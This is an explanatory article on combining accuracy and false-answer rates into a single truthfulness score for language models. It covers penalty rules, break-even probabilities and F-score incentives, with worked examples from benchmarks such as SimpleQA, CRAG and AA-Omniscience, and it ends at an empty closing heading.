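# Combining accuracy and false-claim rates into one truthfulness score for language models

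## Correct, false and missing answers, and the rates built from them

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a factual question correctly, answer it falsely, or abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Developers and outside testers measure this behaviour with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, and publish the results as leaderboards. A truthfulness score combines the three outcomes into one number so that a leaderboard can rank the models.

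Two systems are hard to compare when one gives more correct answers and the other gives fewer false ones. Suppose that on 100 questions one system gets 50 right and 50 wrong, while another gets 42 right and 18 wrong and abstains on 40. The second system gives eight fewer correct answers and 32 fewer false ones. Whether that is better overall depends on how harmful a false answer is, which the counts do not measure.

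Many benchmarks count only correct answers, so a false answer scores the same as a missing one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes how this rewards guessing. If two models are alike except that one guesses wherever the other admits uncertainty, the one that guesses scores higher, because some of its guesses are right and the wrong ones aren't penalized. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues still wanted a single number to summarize the results, "even if it is imperfect".

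### Three shares and four rates

Let c be the share of all questions a system answers correctly, i the share it answers falsely, and a the share on which it abstains. The three sum to 1.

Whether a reply counts towards i or a depends partly on the grading rules. Wei and colleagues count a reply as incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge. For example, a reply is incorrect if it names the right footballer but adds that a second man may have scored too, when he did not. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a 6,000-question test from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, is more lenient in one of its worked examples. The model writes that it does not know who proposed a certain thought experiment but that it could have been either of two philosophers, and the reply is graded "not attempted". The test also has a fourth grade for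 answers that are right but at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" where the reference is 24.8. These answers are neither correct nor false, so for this test a has to include them along with the replies graded "not attempted".

We can calculate four rates from these shares. Accuracy is c and the false-claim rate is i, both with all questions in the denominator.

Attempted accuracy drops the abstentions:

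attempted accuracy = c / (c + i)

Wei and colleagues use "correct given attempted" for the share of attempted answers that are correct. This rate matters to a reader who already has an answer and wonders whether to believe it.

The conditional hallucination rate drops the correct answers instead:

conditional hallucination rate = i / (1 − c)

Since 1 − c equals i + a, this is the share of not-correct responses that are false answers rather than abstentions. A lower share means that the system more often abstains when it does not give the right answer.

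Four invented systems, each given the same 100 questions, illustrate how the rates work. Systems A and B are described above. System C is cautious, and system D abstains on every question.

| System | Correct (accuracy) | False (false-claim rate) | Abstained | Attempted accuracy | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 (50%) | 50 (50%) | 0 | 50/100 = 50% | 50/50 = 100% |
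| B | 42 (42%) | 18 (18%) | 40 | 42/60 = 70% | 18/58 = 31% |
| C | 25 (25%) | 3 (3%) | 72 | 25/28 = 89% | 3/75 = 4% |
| D | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 100 | 0/0, undefined | 0/100 = 0% |

Accuracy ranks the systems A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the false-claim rate ranks them in reverse. System D makes no false claims but is useless, so no measure of falsehood can serve as the whole score. System A's conditional hallucination rate of 100% is less bad than it looks, because any system that never abstains and makes at least one mistake has that rate, even if it gets 99 questions right and one wrong.

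### One name for different quantities

Published work uses "hallucination rate" for at least three fractions that count false answers in much the same way but divide that count by different totals.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a training method that rewards abstention over error, divides false answers by all responses, so its hallucination rate is the false-claim rate i. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) divides by attempted answers only, which gives 1 minus attempted accuracy. *KGHaluBench* (2026) does the same in one of its two hallucination measures, dividing by total responses minus abstentions. Jackson and colleagues and *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare assistants, divide by all responses that are not correct.

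These rates can differ substantially for the same model. The best-known result in *TruthRL* is a model with 56.6% correct answers, 19.4% false answers and 24.0% abstentions. Its hallucination rate is 19% by the paper's definition, which counts false answers as a share of all responses. The same false answers are 26% of attempts (19.4/76.0) and 45% of responses that were not correct (19.4/43.4).

A change of denominator can also reverse the order of two systems. Bang and colleagues put short questions drawn from Wikipedia to 13 models and reported how often each one refused, how often it was right, and how often it was wrong when it did not refuse. From those figures one can work out the other two rates, by multiplying the error rate among attempts by the share of questions attempted and then dividing by 1 − c:

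| Model | Correct | Refused | False, of attempts | False, of all questions | False, of not-correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 4% | 45% | 43% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32% | 57% | 27% | 12% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 83% | 48% | 8% | 9% |

The small Llama model has the worst hallucination rate of the three when the denominator is attempted answers, and the best with either of the other denominators. It refuses five questions in six and is wrong on about half of those it answers. Someone who wants few false answers in total would pick a different model from this table than someone who wants to trust a given answer, and both could cite a "hallucination rate" in support.

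The results for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google model released in November 2025, have probably confused the most readers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) ranked it first among all models for accuracy but also reported a hallucination rate of 88%. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, gives the accuracy as 54% and defines the hallucination rate as "incorrect answers divided by total answers". That definition cannot be right, because 54% correct and 88% incorrect would total 142% of the questions. Another article in the same newsletter, *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro*, gives the correct definition, with refusals in the denominator.

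The false-claim rate follows in two steps. The model failed to give a correct answer to 100 − 54 = 46% of the questions. Of those, 88% were false answers, and 0.88 × 46 is about 40. So roughly 40% of all its answers were false, and some 6% of the questions ended in an abstention or a partial answer. (The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* has 53% for the accuracy, which would make it 41%.) The general form of the conversion is worth keeping at hand:

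false-claim rate = conditional hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

The same newsletter article compares Gemini with Claude Opus 4.5, which had 43% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 58%. Gemini's hallucination rate of 88% is 30 points higher because Claude abstained far more often when it did not have the answer. The difference is smaller as a share of all questions. Claude answered about 33% of them falsely (58% of the 57% it did not get right), against Gemini's 40%. If partial answers are left aside, about 57% of attempted answers were correct for both models (54/94 for Gemini and 43/76 for Claude), so an answer from either was about equally likely to be true.

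A low conditional rate can mislead in the other direction. Jackson and colleagues place Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model with 16% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 26%, in their group of lower knowledge and higher reliability. By the conversion above, its false answers make up 0.26 × 84, or about 22% of all questions, so it gave more false answers than correct ones. "Reliability" here can only mean a readiness to abstain, because around 58% of the model's attempts were wrong, compared with 43% for Gemini, which has a hallucination rate of 88%.

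The effect gets stronger as models improve, because 1 − c shrinks and a handful of errors fills more of it. In late 2026 Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version with 3,000 questions, has Claude Fable 5.2 in first place with 79% accuracy and a net score, correct minus false, of 67. That implies false answers to about 12% of the questions. It also implies a conditional hallucination rate of roughly 12/21, or 57%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.5 had on the older test with nearly three times as many false answers. (The two versions of the test are not strictly comparable.)

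The conditional rate is still a useful statistic, and a change in it can be good evidence. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "hallucinates half as much" as its predecessor, based on a fall in the conditional rate from 92% to 51%, or 45% in relative terms. Accuracy also rose by four points, so both factors in the conversion formula fell. The share of all questions with a false answer must therefore have fallen by more than 45%, so the claim also holds when the rate is calculated over all questions.

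A similar problem arises in code generation. Models that write programs sometimes call for software packages that do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports both the share of all package names that are invented and the share of all responses that contain at least one invented name. A refusal contains no package names, so it does not change the first rate but lowers the second. Refusal rates in that study range from about 1% to 32% depending on the model, which is enough to affect comparisons between models.

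Researchers also disagree about what "hallucination" means. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods. Bang and colleagues use it only for output that conflicts with the model's training data or input, and they call conflict with real-world facts a problem of factuality. Their example is a model with training data up to September 2023 that is asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place. The model answers Tokyo. The correct answer is Paris, so the reply is false, but under their definition it is not a hallucination because it matches the training data. The false-claim rate does not depend on which definition is used, since it counts answers that disagree with the reference answer, whatever the cause.

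A system is truthful if what it asserts is true, and honest if it believes what it asserts. In the Olympics case, the model that says Tokyo may be honest, but c, i and a would be the same if it were lying.

### Linear and nonlinear rules

A rule for combining the shares is linear if the score is a fixed weighted sum of them:

score = (weight for correct) × c + (weight for false) × i + (weight for abstained) × a

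This is the same as giving each question a fixed number of points that depends only on its own outcome, then taking the average. The net score is a rule of this type. It gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a false one and 0 for an abstention. Wei and colleagues use the same weights by default in *TruthRL*.

Under a nonlinear rule, the value of one more answer depends on how the system did on the other questions. One example is c@1, which *A Survey on Legal Question Answering Systems* (2021) recommends for settings where a wrong answer is worse than none. In the notation used here, it is c + c × a. A correct answer counts in full, and each abstention earns credit equal to the system's accuracy. Answering "I don't know" to the same question is therefore worth half a point for a system that gets 50 questions in 100 right, but a fifth of a point for one that gets 20 right.

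A weighted sum of accuracy and the false-claim rate is linear in the counts of correct and false answers, because both rates are divided by the fixed number of questions. The sum stops being linear if it includes a rate whose denominator depends on the system's answers, such as attempted accuracy or the conditional hallucination rate. This is easy to miss because the weights are fixed and the formula still looks linear.

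The more questions a system answers correctly, the more one additional false answer raises its conditional hallucination rate. In the running example, turning one abstention into a false answer raises the false-claim rate by one percentage point for any system. The conditional hallucination rate rises by 1/75, or 1.3 points, for system C, and by 1/58, or 1.7 points, for system B. For a system with 90 correct answers and 10 abstentions, it rises by 1/10, or 10 points.

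The conditional hallucination rate can rise when a system gives more correct answers and the same number of false ones. Suppose system B turns one abstention into a correct answer, so that its counts of correct, false and missing answers go from 42/18/40 to 43/18/39. Its conditional hallucination rate rises from 18/58 (31.0%) to 18/57 (31.6%), because the same 18 false answers are divided by a smaller number of not-correct responses.

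Artificial Analysis' widely read general Intelligence Index includes a sum of this sort. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index gives a 10% weight to accuracy on the company's knowledge test and a 5% weight to 1 minus the conditional hallucination rate. Although both weights are fixed, the penalty for a false answer depends on how many of the other questions the model got right.

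## Linear scores: a fixed penalty for each false answer

The plainest way to make a false answer count for less than a missing one is to take points away for it. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention earn 0 and a false answer lose L points. The average over all questions is

score = c − L × i

L is the number of correct answers a system needs to offset one false answer. When L = 0, the score equals accuracy, and when L = 1, it equals the net score.

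### The break-even probability

Suppose a system has a candidate answer whose chance of being right is p. If the system gives the answer, it earns 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p. Its expected score on the question is

p − L × (1 − p)

An abstention scores 0, so answering does better on average when this quantity is above zero:

p − L + L × p > 0

p × (1 + L) > L

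p > L / (1 + L)

The fraction L/(1 + L) is the break-even probability. The table lists it for five penalties, along with the expected score of an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

| Penalty L | Break-even probability | Expected score at p = 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.2 |
| 4 | 80% | −0.5 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.0 |

Turned round, the formula gives the penalty that goes with a chosen threshold t, which is L = t/(1 − t). The penalty climbs steeply near certainty: a threshold of 95% takes a penalty of 19, and 99% takes a penalty of 99. (Kalai and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, pair a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2. That is a slip, since their own formula gives 3.)

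The p in this derivation is the real chance of being right, but a system can act only on its own estimate. An overconfident system might put its chances at 90% when it is right 70% of the time. At L = 4 it will answer and lose half a point per answer on average. So a linear score depends on both how much a system knows and how accurately it estimates its chance of being right.

The break-even probability also marks the point where the score for a whole test turns positive. If c is greater than L × i, then adding L × c to both sides gives c × (1 + L) > L × (c + i), and so

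c / (c + i) > L / (1 + L)

The left-hand side is attempted accuracy, so a system scores above zero only if its attempted accuracy is higher than the break-even probability.

Here are the four invented systems from the previous section, scored in points per 100 questions:

| System | Correct / false / abstained | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 / 50 / 0 | 50 | 0 | −100 | −400 |
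| B | 42 / 18 / 40 | 42 | 24 | −12 | −120 |
| C | 25 / 3 / 72 | 25 | 22 | 16 | −2 |
| D | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each system comes first at one of the four penalties. System D never answers, so it scores 0, the same as using no system. It comes first at L = 9 because 25 of system C's 28 answers (89%) were right, just short of the 90% needed to break even. Someone who loses nine times as much from a false answer as they gain from a correct one would therefore be better off without A, B or C.

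Real systems can score below zero too. Wei and colleagues tested eight models on SimpleQA in 2024, and none of them got more than 47% of its attempts right, so all eight would have scored below zero at L = 1. The best of them, OpenAI's o1-preview, had 42.7% correct and 48.1% false, for a score of −5.4. Answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher, at zero. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to four newer models and stated the scoring in the prompt. All four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the current version of AA-Omniscience with about 79% correct and 12% false, would score 79 − 36 = 43 at L = 3, but 79 − 108 = −29 at L = 9.

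### Credit for abstaining, and the general form

A benchmark can instead leave false answers at 0 and pay for abstentions. Suppose an abstention earns t points, where t is between 0 and 1. Subtracting t from every outcome and then dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty rule again:

| | Correct | Abstained | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit rule | 1 | t | 0 |
| After subtracting t | 1 − t | 0 | −t |
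| After dividing by 1 − t | 1 | 0 | −t/(1 − t) |

The last row is the penalty rule with L = t/(1 − t), or equivalently t = L/(1 + L). Every system's score goes through the same two steps, so the ranking and the break-even probability can't change. For example, with a credit of 0.75, system B gets 42 + 0.75 × 40 = 72 points out of 100. Subtracting 75 and dividing by 0.25 gives −12, its score in the table above at L = 3.

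Kalai and colleagues write out this rescaling and use the credit version in their experiments because people find its incentives easier to understand. The credit equals the break-even probability. If an abstention earns 75% of a point, answering gives a higher expected score when the chance of being right is above 75%.

The two versions do differ when averaged with other benchmarks. Credit scores lie between 0 and 1, while penalty scores lie between −L and 1, and the gap between any two systems is 1 + L times as large in the penalty version. At L = 9, the test would therefore contribute ten times as much to the gap between two systems on a composite index if scored with penalties rather than credits, at the same nominal weight.

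The most general linear rule has three weights:

score = w1 × c + w2 × a − w3 × i

Answering now has an expected value of p × w1 − (1 − p) × w3, and abstaining is worth w2. Setting the first above the second and collecting the terms in p gives

p > (w2 + w3) / (w1 + w3)

This assumes that a correct answer is worth more than an abstention, and an abstention more than a false answer. For example, a help desk might value a correct answer at 2 points, a false answer at −4, and an abstention, which passes the customer to a person, at 0.5. Its break-even probability is then (0.5 + 4)/(2 + 4), or 75%.

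Two organisations can argue about all three weights even though their rankings depend on only one number, L = (w2 + w3)/(w1 − w2). Because c, i and a sum to 1, subtracting w2 from the score and dividing by w1 − w2 returns it to the form c − L × i. For the help desk, L is 4.5/1.5 = 3.

### Exams and Chow's rule

Exam boards dealt with guessing long before there were language models. On a multiple-choice paper with k options per question, a candidate who guesses blindly gets one question in k right. The traditional correction, known as formula scoring, is

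score = right answers − wrong answers / (k − 1)

This is the linear rule with L = 1/(k − 1). The break-even probability, L/(1 + L), is then 1/k, which is a blind guesser's chance of being right. With five options and 100 questions, a blind guesser gets 20 right and 80 wrong on average, for a score of 20 − 80/4 = 0. A candidate who can rule out one option has a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly among the rest, and gains an average of 1/16 of a point per question by guessing.

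Kalai and colleagues list exams that penalise wrong answers or once did, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE, the American AMC mathematics contests, and earlier versions of the SAT and GRE. The instructions explain the scoring, so candidates can work out when a guess is worthwhile.

The exam correction has a narrower purpose than the penalties in tests of language models. It cancels the expected gain from guessing but does not account for the harm a wrong answer might do. An open question has so many possible wrong answers that guessing gains almost nothing. A blind guess at someone's birthday is right about one time in 365, so the neutral penalty would be 1/364 of a point. Penalties between 1 and 9 therefore have to be justified by what happens to a person who believes a wrong answer.

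That way of thinking appeared earlier in pattern recognition. Kalai and colleagues call error penalties a "classic approach" and cite C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. Suppose a machine that reads printed characters can either name a character or reject it and leave it for a person to check. A correct reading carries no penalty, a misreading carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty of r. Under what engineers call Chow's rule, the machine should reject whenever the chance that its best guess is wrong exceeds r, which means the chance that it is right is below 1 − r.

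In the three-weight form, Chow's costs are w1 = 0, w2 = −r and w3 = 1, which give the same break-even of 1 − r. If checking a character by hand costs a fifth as much as a misreading, the machine should answer only when its reading is at least 80% likely to be correct, the same threshold as with L = 4.

### Benchmarks that use the rule

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) call the linear score in *CRAG* "truthfulness". CRAG is a set of 4,409 questions for testing retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents before it answers. Human graders sort the replies into perfect (1 point), acceptable (0.5, for a useful reply with minor errors), missing (0) and incorrect (−1), and truthfulness is the average. Missing replies include "I don't know", system errors and requests to clarify the question. Yang and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that a hallucinated answer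 can harm users' trust more than a missing one. That argument supports having a penalty, but not any particular size.

When language models do the grading, CRAG merges perfect and acceptable replies into one grade worth a full point, which raises the scores. When people graded Microsoft's Copilot Pro, 62.6% of its replies were perfect, 11.7% acceptable and 17.9% incorrect, for a truthfulness score of 50.6%. With merged grades, its score would have been 74.3 − 17.9 = 56.4%.

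The penalty changed the paper's conclusion about retrieval. Without retrieval, GPT-4 Turbo answered 33.5% of the questions correctly and 13.5% falsely, so its truthfulness was 20.0%. With web pages and a database to draw on, it answered 43.6% correctly but 30.1% falsely, and its truthfulness fell to 13.4%. Accuracy alone would have shown a gain of ten points from retrieval.

Later work on CRAG has kept the three-way version. *KERAG* (2025) reports truthfulness as accuracy minus the hallucination rate. Its question-answering system, also called KERAG, scores 0.529, against 0.458 for the best earlier system. KERAG has the highest false-claim rate of the seven systems compared, at 20.2%, but it ranks first because it answers 73.2% of the questions correctly, which outweighs the errors at L = 1.

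For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues suggested a penalty without fixing its size. They had found that their main summary measure, an F-score, can reward guessing, and they offered the linear rule as a measure without this flaw. However, anyone using the rule has to choose a "somewhat arbitrary" penalty for their purpose. Wei and colleagues gave the example of a penalty of 9, which gives a model a score above zero only if at least 90% of its attempts are right.

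AA-Omniscience fixes the penalty at 1. Jackson and colleagues used an automated agent to write its questions from authoritative sources, covering 42 topics in six fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models get no search tools. Their instructions are to give just the answer, and to be clear if they don't know it, because that is better than getting it wrong. Another model then grades the replies, and the score is

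100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The instruction ranks the outcomes but does not give their scores. "Better" is consistent with any penalty above zero, so a model can't work out from the prompt that the break-even is 50%.

The separate grade for partially correct answers also shifts that break-even a little. Partial answers score 0, so the expected score depends only on the chances of being right and of being false. An answer with a 40% chance of being right, a 30% chance of being partly right and a 30% chance of being false has an expected score of +0.1, so it is worth giving even though it is probably not fully correct.

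Jackson and colleagues justify the penalty of 1 on the grounds that a score of zero then means the model gives as many false answers as correct ones. In the launch announcement, the company added that a model should never make up factual information, whereas in a task like coding an attempt that might fail can still be useful. This distinction is a reason to penalise errors on factual tests in particular, but it supports a penalty of 2 or 5 as well as it supports 1.

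A model that refused every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth among the 36 models tested. No model came close to doing this, since even the most cautious attempted 42% of the questions, but Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct half a point for each false answer instead of a full point. A model that answered everything and got half of it right would then score 25 instead of 0. The break-even accuracy on attempted questions would drop from 50% to 33%, so a model that refused every question would still beat any model that got fewer than a third of its attempts right.

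Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 in October 2026, renaming the measure from Omniscience Index to Net Score but keeping the formula. Most models score lower than before because the company removed questions that had become too easy. Kalai and colleagues write of such net scores that a 50% threshold is "not uniformly appropriate", though arguably better than the 0% threshold of plain accuracy. They point out that inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than inventing a capacity limit for an elevator.

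Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) use a higher penalty, L = 4, to test commercial RAG products in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*. They chose it because they want a company's document assistant to answer when it is at least 80% confident and otherwise decline. This is the only reason in this group of papers that leads to a specific number, although the 80% is itself a judgment. They put 1,000 questions to three products and to a model without retrieval, three times each, and did not give the products the scoring rule.

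| System | Correct | Abstained | Published score, L = 4 | Published score, L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI RAG | 94.8% | 3.3% | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| Gemini RAG | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.793 | 0.588 |
| CustomGPT.ai RAG | 86.6% | 11.1% | 0.767 | 0.645 |
| No retrieval | 28.6% | 16.0% | −1.933 | not given |

The published scores include an extra rule. For 18 of the questions, which Do Rosario and colleagues call canaries, the documents supplied to the products did not contain the answer. A product that answers a canary receives the full penalty even if the answer is true. The score is still linear, because each question's points depend only on its own outcome, but it no longer equals c − L × i.

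The extra rule matters for the ranking. Do Rosario and colleagues report that CustomGPT.ai overtakes Gemini somewhere between L = 4 and L = 9, and present this as the growing cost of never abstaining. Their counts make it possible to take the canary rule out again. Gemini gave 90 false answers in 3,000, or 3.0%, and CustomGPT.ai gave 67, or about 2.2%. At L = 9 the plain linear scores are 0.968 − 0.270 = 0.70 for Gemini and 0.866 − 0.201 = 0.66 for CustomGPT.ai, so Gemini stays ahead. The reversal comes from 33 true answers by Gemini that count as violations. A buyer who needs answers drawn strictly from the company's own documents may well want that rule, but it punishes something other than falsehood. (All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, a conflict they disclose, and OpenAI's product comes first at every penalty they tried.)

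### Averages, subsets and faulty answer keys

A linear score is an average of points per question, so the score on a whole test is the average of the scores on its parts, weighted by the number of questions in each. A model that scores 60 on one half of the questions and −20 on the other scores 20 overall. This makes it easy to reweight a test for a particular use. Yang and colleagues reweighted CRAG's question types by how often they occur in real traffic, keeping the penalty the same. Copilot Pro rose from 50.6% to 60.5%, while ChatGPT Plus rose only from 41.5% to 41.8% and dropped from third place to last of five. The mix of questions can matter as much as the value of L, but publishers seldom discuss it at the same length.

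It also means that a fair sample of the questions gives a fair estimate of the score on the full set. When Artificial Analysis compared net scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 across 86 models, the average difference was 0.2 points.

The same additivity keeps the incentive to answer constant from one question to the next. Suppose one system has 90 correct answers out of 99, another has 10 out of 99, and each has one question left, with a 60% chance of getting it right. At L = 1, answering raises the expected total by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points for both. Unlike under the F-score, this gain does not depend on the rest of the test, so a developer can apply one confidence threshold to every question.

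High penalties require an accurate answer key. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are flawed, for example because the wording is ambiguous or there is a second valid answer. In the worst case, a system that knew everything and answered every question would be marked correct on 97% and false on 3%. It would score 94 out of 100 at L = 1 and 97 − 27 = 70 at L = 9. Above a penalty of about 32, it would score lower than system D. On a test with that error rate, a score that uses a break-even probability much above 90% measures the quality of the answer key as well as the model.

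## The F-score and attempted accuracy

Every linear rule except plain accuracy requires someone to choose a penalty for false answers. Attempted accuracy, c/(c + i), is the share of attempted answers that are correct. It seems to avoid that choice, because false answers lower it without anyone having to decide how harmful they are.

A system can inflate its attempted accuracy by answering fewer questions. If it answers only the one question out of 100 it is surest of, and gets it right, it scores 100%. Another answer raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is higher than the current attempted accuracy. For system B in the running example, with 42 correct answers and 18 false ones, that threshold is 70%. If system B drops its least certain answers, its attempted accuracy rises, and so does the threshold for the remaining answers. A system optimized only for attempted accuracy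 would therefore end up answering almost nothing.

### SimpleQA's remedy

Wei and colleagues wanted SimpleQA to have short questions with indisputable answers that models still found hard. One annotator wrote each question and its answer, and a second answered it without seeing the first one's answer. They kept the question only if the two answers agreed. The first annotator also had to check four responses from OpenAI models and could use the question only if at least one was wrong. Answers must not change over time, so a question about a television character's partner has to name the season. A ChatGPT model grades the replies. When Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies, they disagreed with two of the grades.

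To get a single number, they took the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy, which is known as an F-score. The harmonic mean is 2 divided by the sum of the reciprocals:

F = 2 / (1/c + (c + i)/c)

F = 2c / (1 + c + i)

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts. The system that answers one question in 100 has an accuracy of 1% and an attempted accuracy of 100%. Their ordinary average is 50.5%, but the F-score is 2/101, or about 2%.

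The formula also has a reading in plain counts. It divides the number of correct answers by the average of two totals, the number of questions and the number of attempts. System B has 42 correct answers, 100 questions and 60 attempts, so its F-score is 42/80 = 0.525. System A scores 0.500, system C 0.391 and system D, which never answers, 0. (Tests of long answers use a variant called F1@K, in which a target number of facts replaces the number of questions.)

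Wei and colleagues write the F-score's denominator as 2c + 2i + n, where c, i and n are the numbers of correct, incorrect and unanswered questions. A false answer adds two to the denominator and an abstention adds one, so a system improves its F-score when it replaces a false answer with "I don't know".

### When a guess raises the F-score

Suppose a system has C correct answers and I false ones on N questions, so that F = 2C/(N + C + I). It is considering one more answer, with probability p of being right. The answer adds 2p to the numerator on average. It adds exactly 1 to the denominator, because it is one more attempt whether or not it is right. Answering pays if

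(2C + 2p) / (N + C + I + 1) > 2C / (N + C + I)

Multiplying out and cancelling the common terms leaves

p > C / (N + C + I) = F/2

The break-even probability is half the system's current F-score. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved the equivalent result for classifiers in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*: the best cut-off is half the highest F-score the classifier can reach. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives this again in a few lines by setting a derivative to zero.

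Wei and colleagues credit Adam Kalai, later the first author of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, with pointing out that their score can reward guessing. Their appendix shows that a guess with at least a 50% chance of being right always raises the expected F-score. This understates the problem, because the threshold is half the system's current F-score. An F-score cannot exceed 1, so the threshold is never above 50%, and for most systems it is well below.

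For system B the threshold is 0.525/2, or about 26%. The table shows the effect of ten more guesses at several probabilities of being right.

| Chance each guess is right | Correct / false / abstained | F-score | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra guesses | 42 / 18 / 40 | 0.525 | 24 |
| 20% | 44 / 26 / 30 | 0.518 | 18 |
| 30% | 45 / 25 / 30 | 0.529 | 20 |
| 40% | 46 / 24 / 30 | 0.541 | 22 |
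| 60% | 48 / 22 / 30 | 0.565 | 26 |

Ten guesses that each have a 40% chance of being correct produce, on average, four correct answers and six false ones. This raises the F-score and lowers the net score. The same happens with any guess that has between a 26% and 50% chance of being correct.

### The penalty inside the F-score

The F-score does contain a penalty for false answers, although nobody sets it. Take all the systems that share an F-score of f. Their shares satisfy 2c = f × (1 + c + i), which rearranges to

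c − [f/(2 − f)] × i = f/(2 − f)

The left-hand side is a linear score with L = f/(2 − f). So among systems with an F-score of 0.5, the penalty for a false answer is a third of the credit for a correct one. At 0.3 the penalty is less than a fifth of the credit, and the two are equal only at a perfect F-score of 1.

Weak systems therefore get the most encouragement to guess. These are four of the eight models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2024, with the last two columns worked out from their figures:

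| Model | Correct | False | Abstained | F-score | Break-even | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4 | 19% | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0 | 18% | −7.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 8.6 | 4% | −81.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 8.2 | 4% | −14.5 |

GPT-4o mini has a higher F-score than Claude 3 Haiku, even though it answers nine in ten questions falsely. Claude 3 Haiku could have overtaken it by guessing on every question it declined. If one in twenty of those guesses had been right, its F-score would have risen from 8.2 to 8.9, while the share of all questions it answered falsely would have risen from about 20% to 91%.

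Another theorem in the paper by Lipton and colleagues covers the extreme case of a program that cannot distinguish its good guesses from its bad ones. Such a program maximises its F-score by predicting that every item belongs to the class. A question-answering system with a 5% chance of being right on each question would therefore maximise its F-score by answering them all.

The break-even probability is higher for strong systems. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly and 12% falsely, which would give an F-score of 158/191 = 0.83 and a break-even of 41%. Giving an answer with a 30% chance of being correct would therefore lower its expected score, but would raise that of a weaker system with a break-even below 30%.

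### Weighting the two parts

A more general version of the F-score has a weight, β, that shifts it towards attempted accuracy (β below 1) or accuracy (β above 1):

F_β = (1 + β²) × c / (β² + c + i)

In counts, one more answer adds (1 + β²) × p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so answering pays when

p > F_β / (1 + β²)

With β = 1, the break-even accuracy for a guess is again F/2. With β = 0.5, system B scores 0.618 and its break-even is 0.618/1.25, or 49%, so ten guesses at 40% accuracy now lower its score to 0.605. As β approaches 0, the score approaches attempted accuracy, for which the break-even equals the score itself.

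A small β discourages guessing, but the threshold for answering still depends on the system's performance. At β = 0.5, the threshold reaches its maximum of 80% only for a system with a perfect score. A system that scores 0.2 would gain from any guess with a better than 16% chance of being right. No choice of β sets the threshold at 80% for every system, but a linear rule with L = 4 does.

### Subsets and silence

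The F-score of a whole test is not the average of the F-scores of its parts. It can even reverse a comparison that comes out the same way on every part. Take two invented systems, X and Y, and a test with 50 easy and 50 hard questions:

| | X: correct / false / abstained | X: F-score | Y: correct / false / abstained | Y: F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 46 / 0 / 4 | 0.96 | 45 / 5 / 0 | 0.90 |
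| Hard half | 10 / 40 / 0 | 0.20 | 5 / 0 / 45 | 0.18 |
| Whole test | 56 / 40 / 4 | 0.57 | 50 / 5 / 45 | 0.65 |

System X has the higher F-score on each half of the test but the lower F-score overall. Each half is weighted by its number of questions plus the number the system attempted, so a system's overall score depends more on the parts where it answers more. X answered every hard question and Y answered few of them, so X's poor result on those questions counts for more. This reversal can't happen with a linear score.

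A system that never answers scores 0 on the F-score, the lowest possible score. The F-score therefore doesn't rank system D above systems that know something, whereas a linear rule with L = 9 does. But a system that answers every question falsely also scores 0, because i has no effect on the score when c is zero. The F-score thus can't distinguish a harmless system from a thoroughly misleading one when neither gets anything right. A silent system can also raise its expected score by making any guess that has some chance of being right.

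### Criticism and defence

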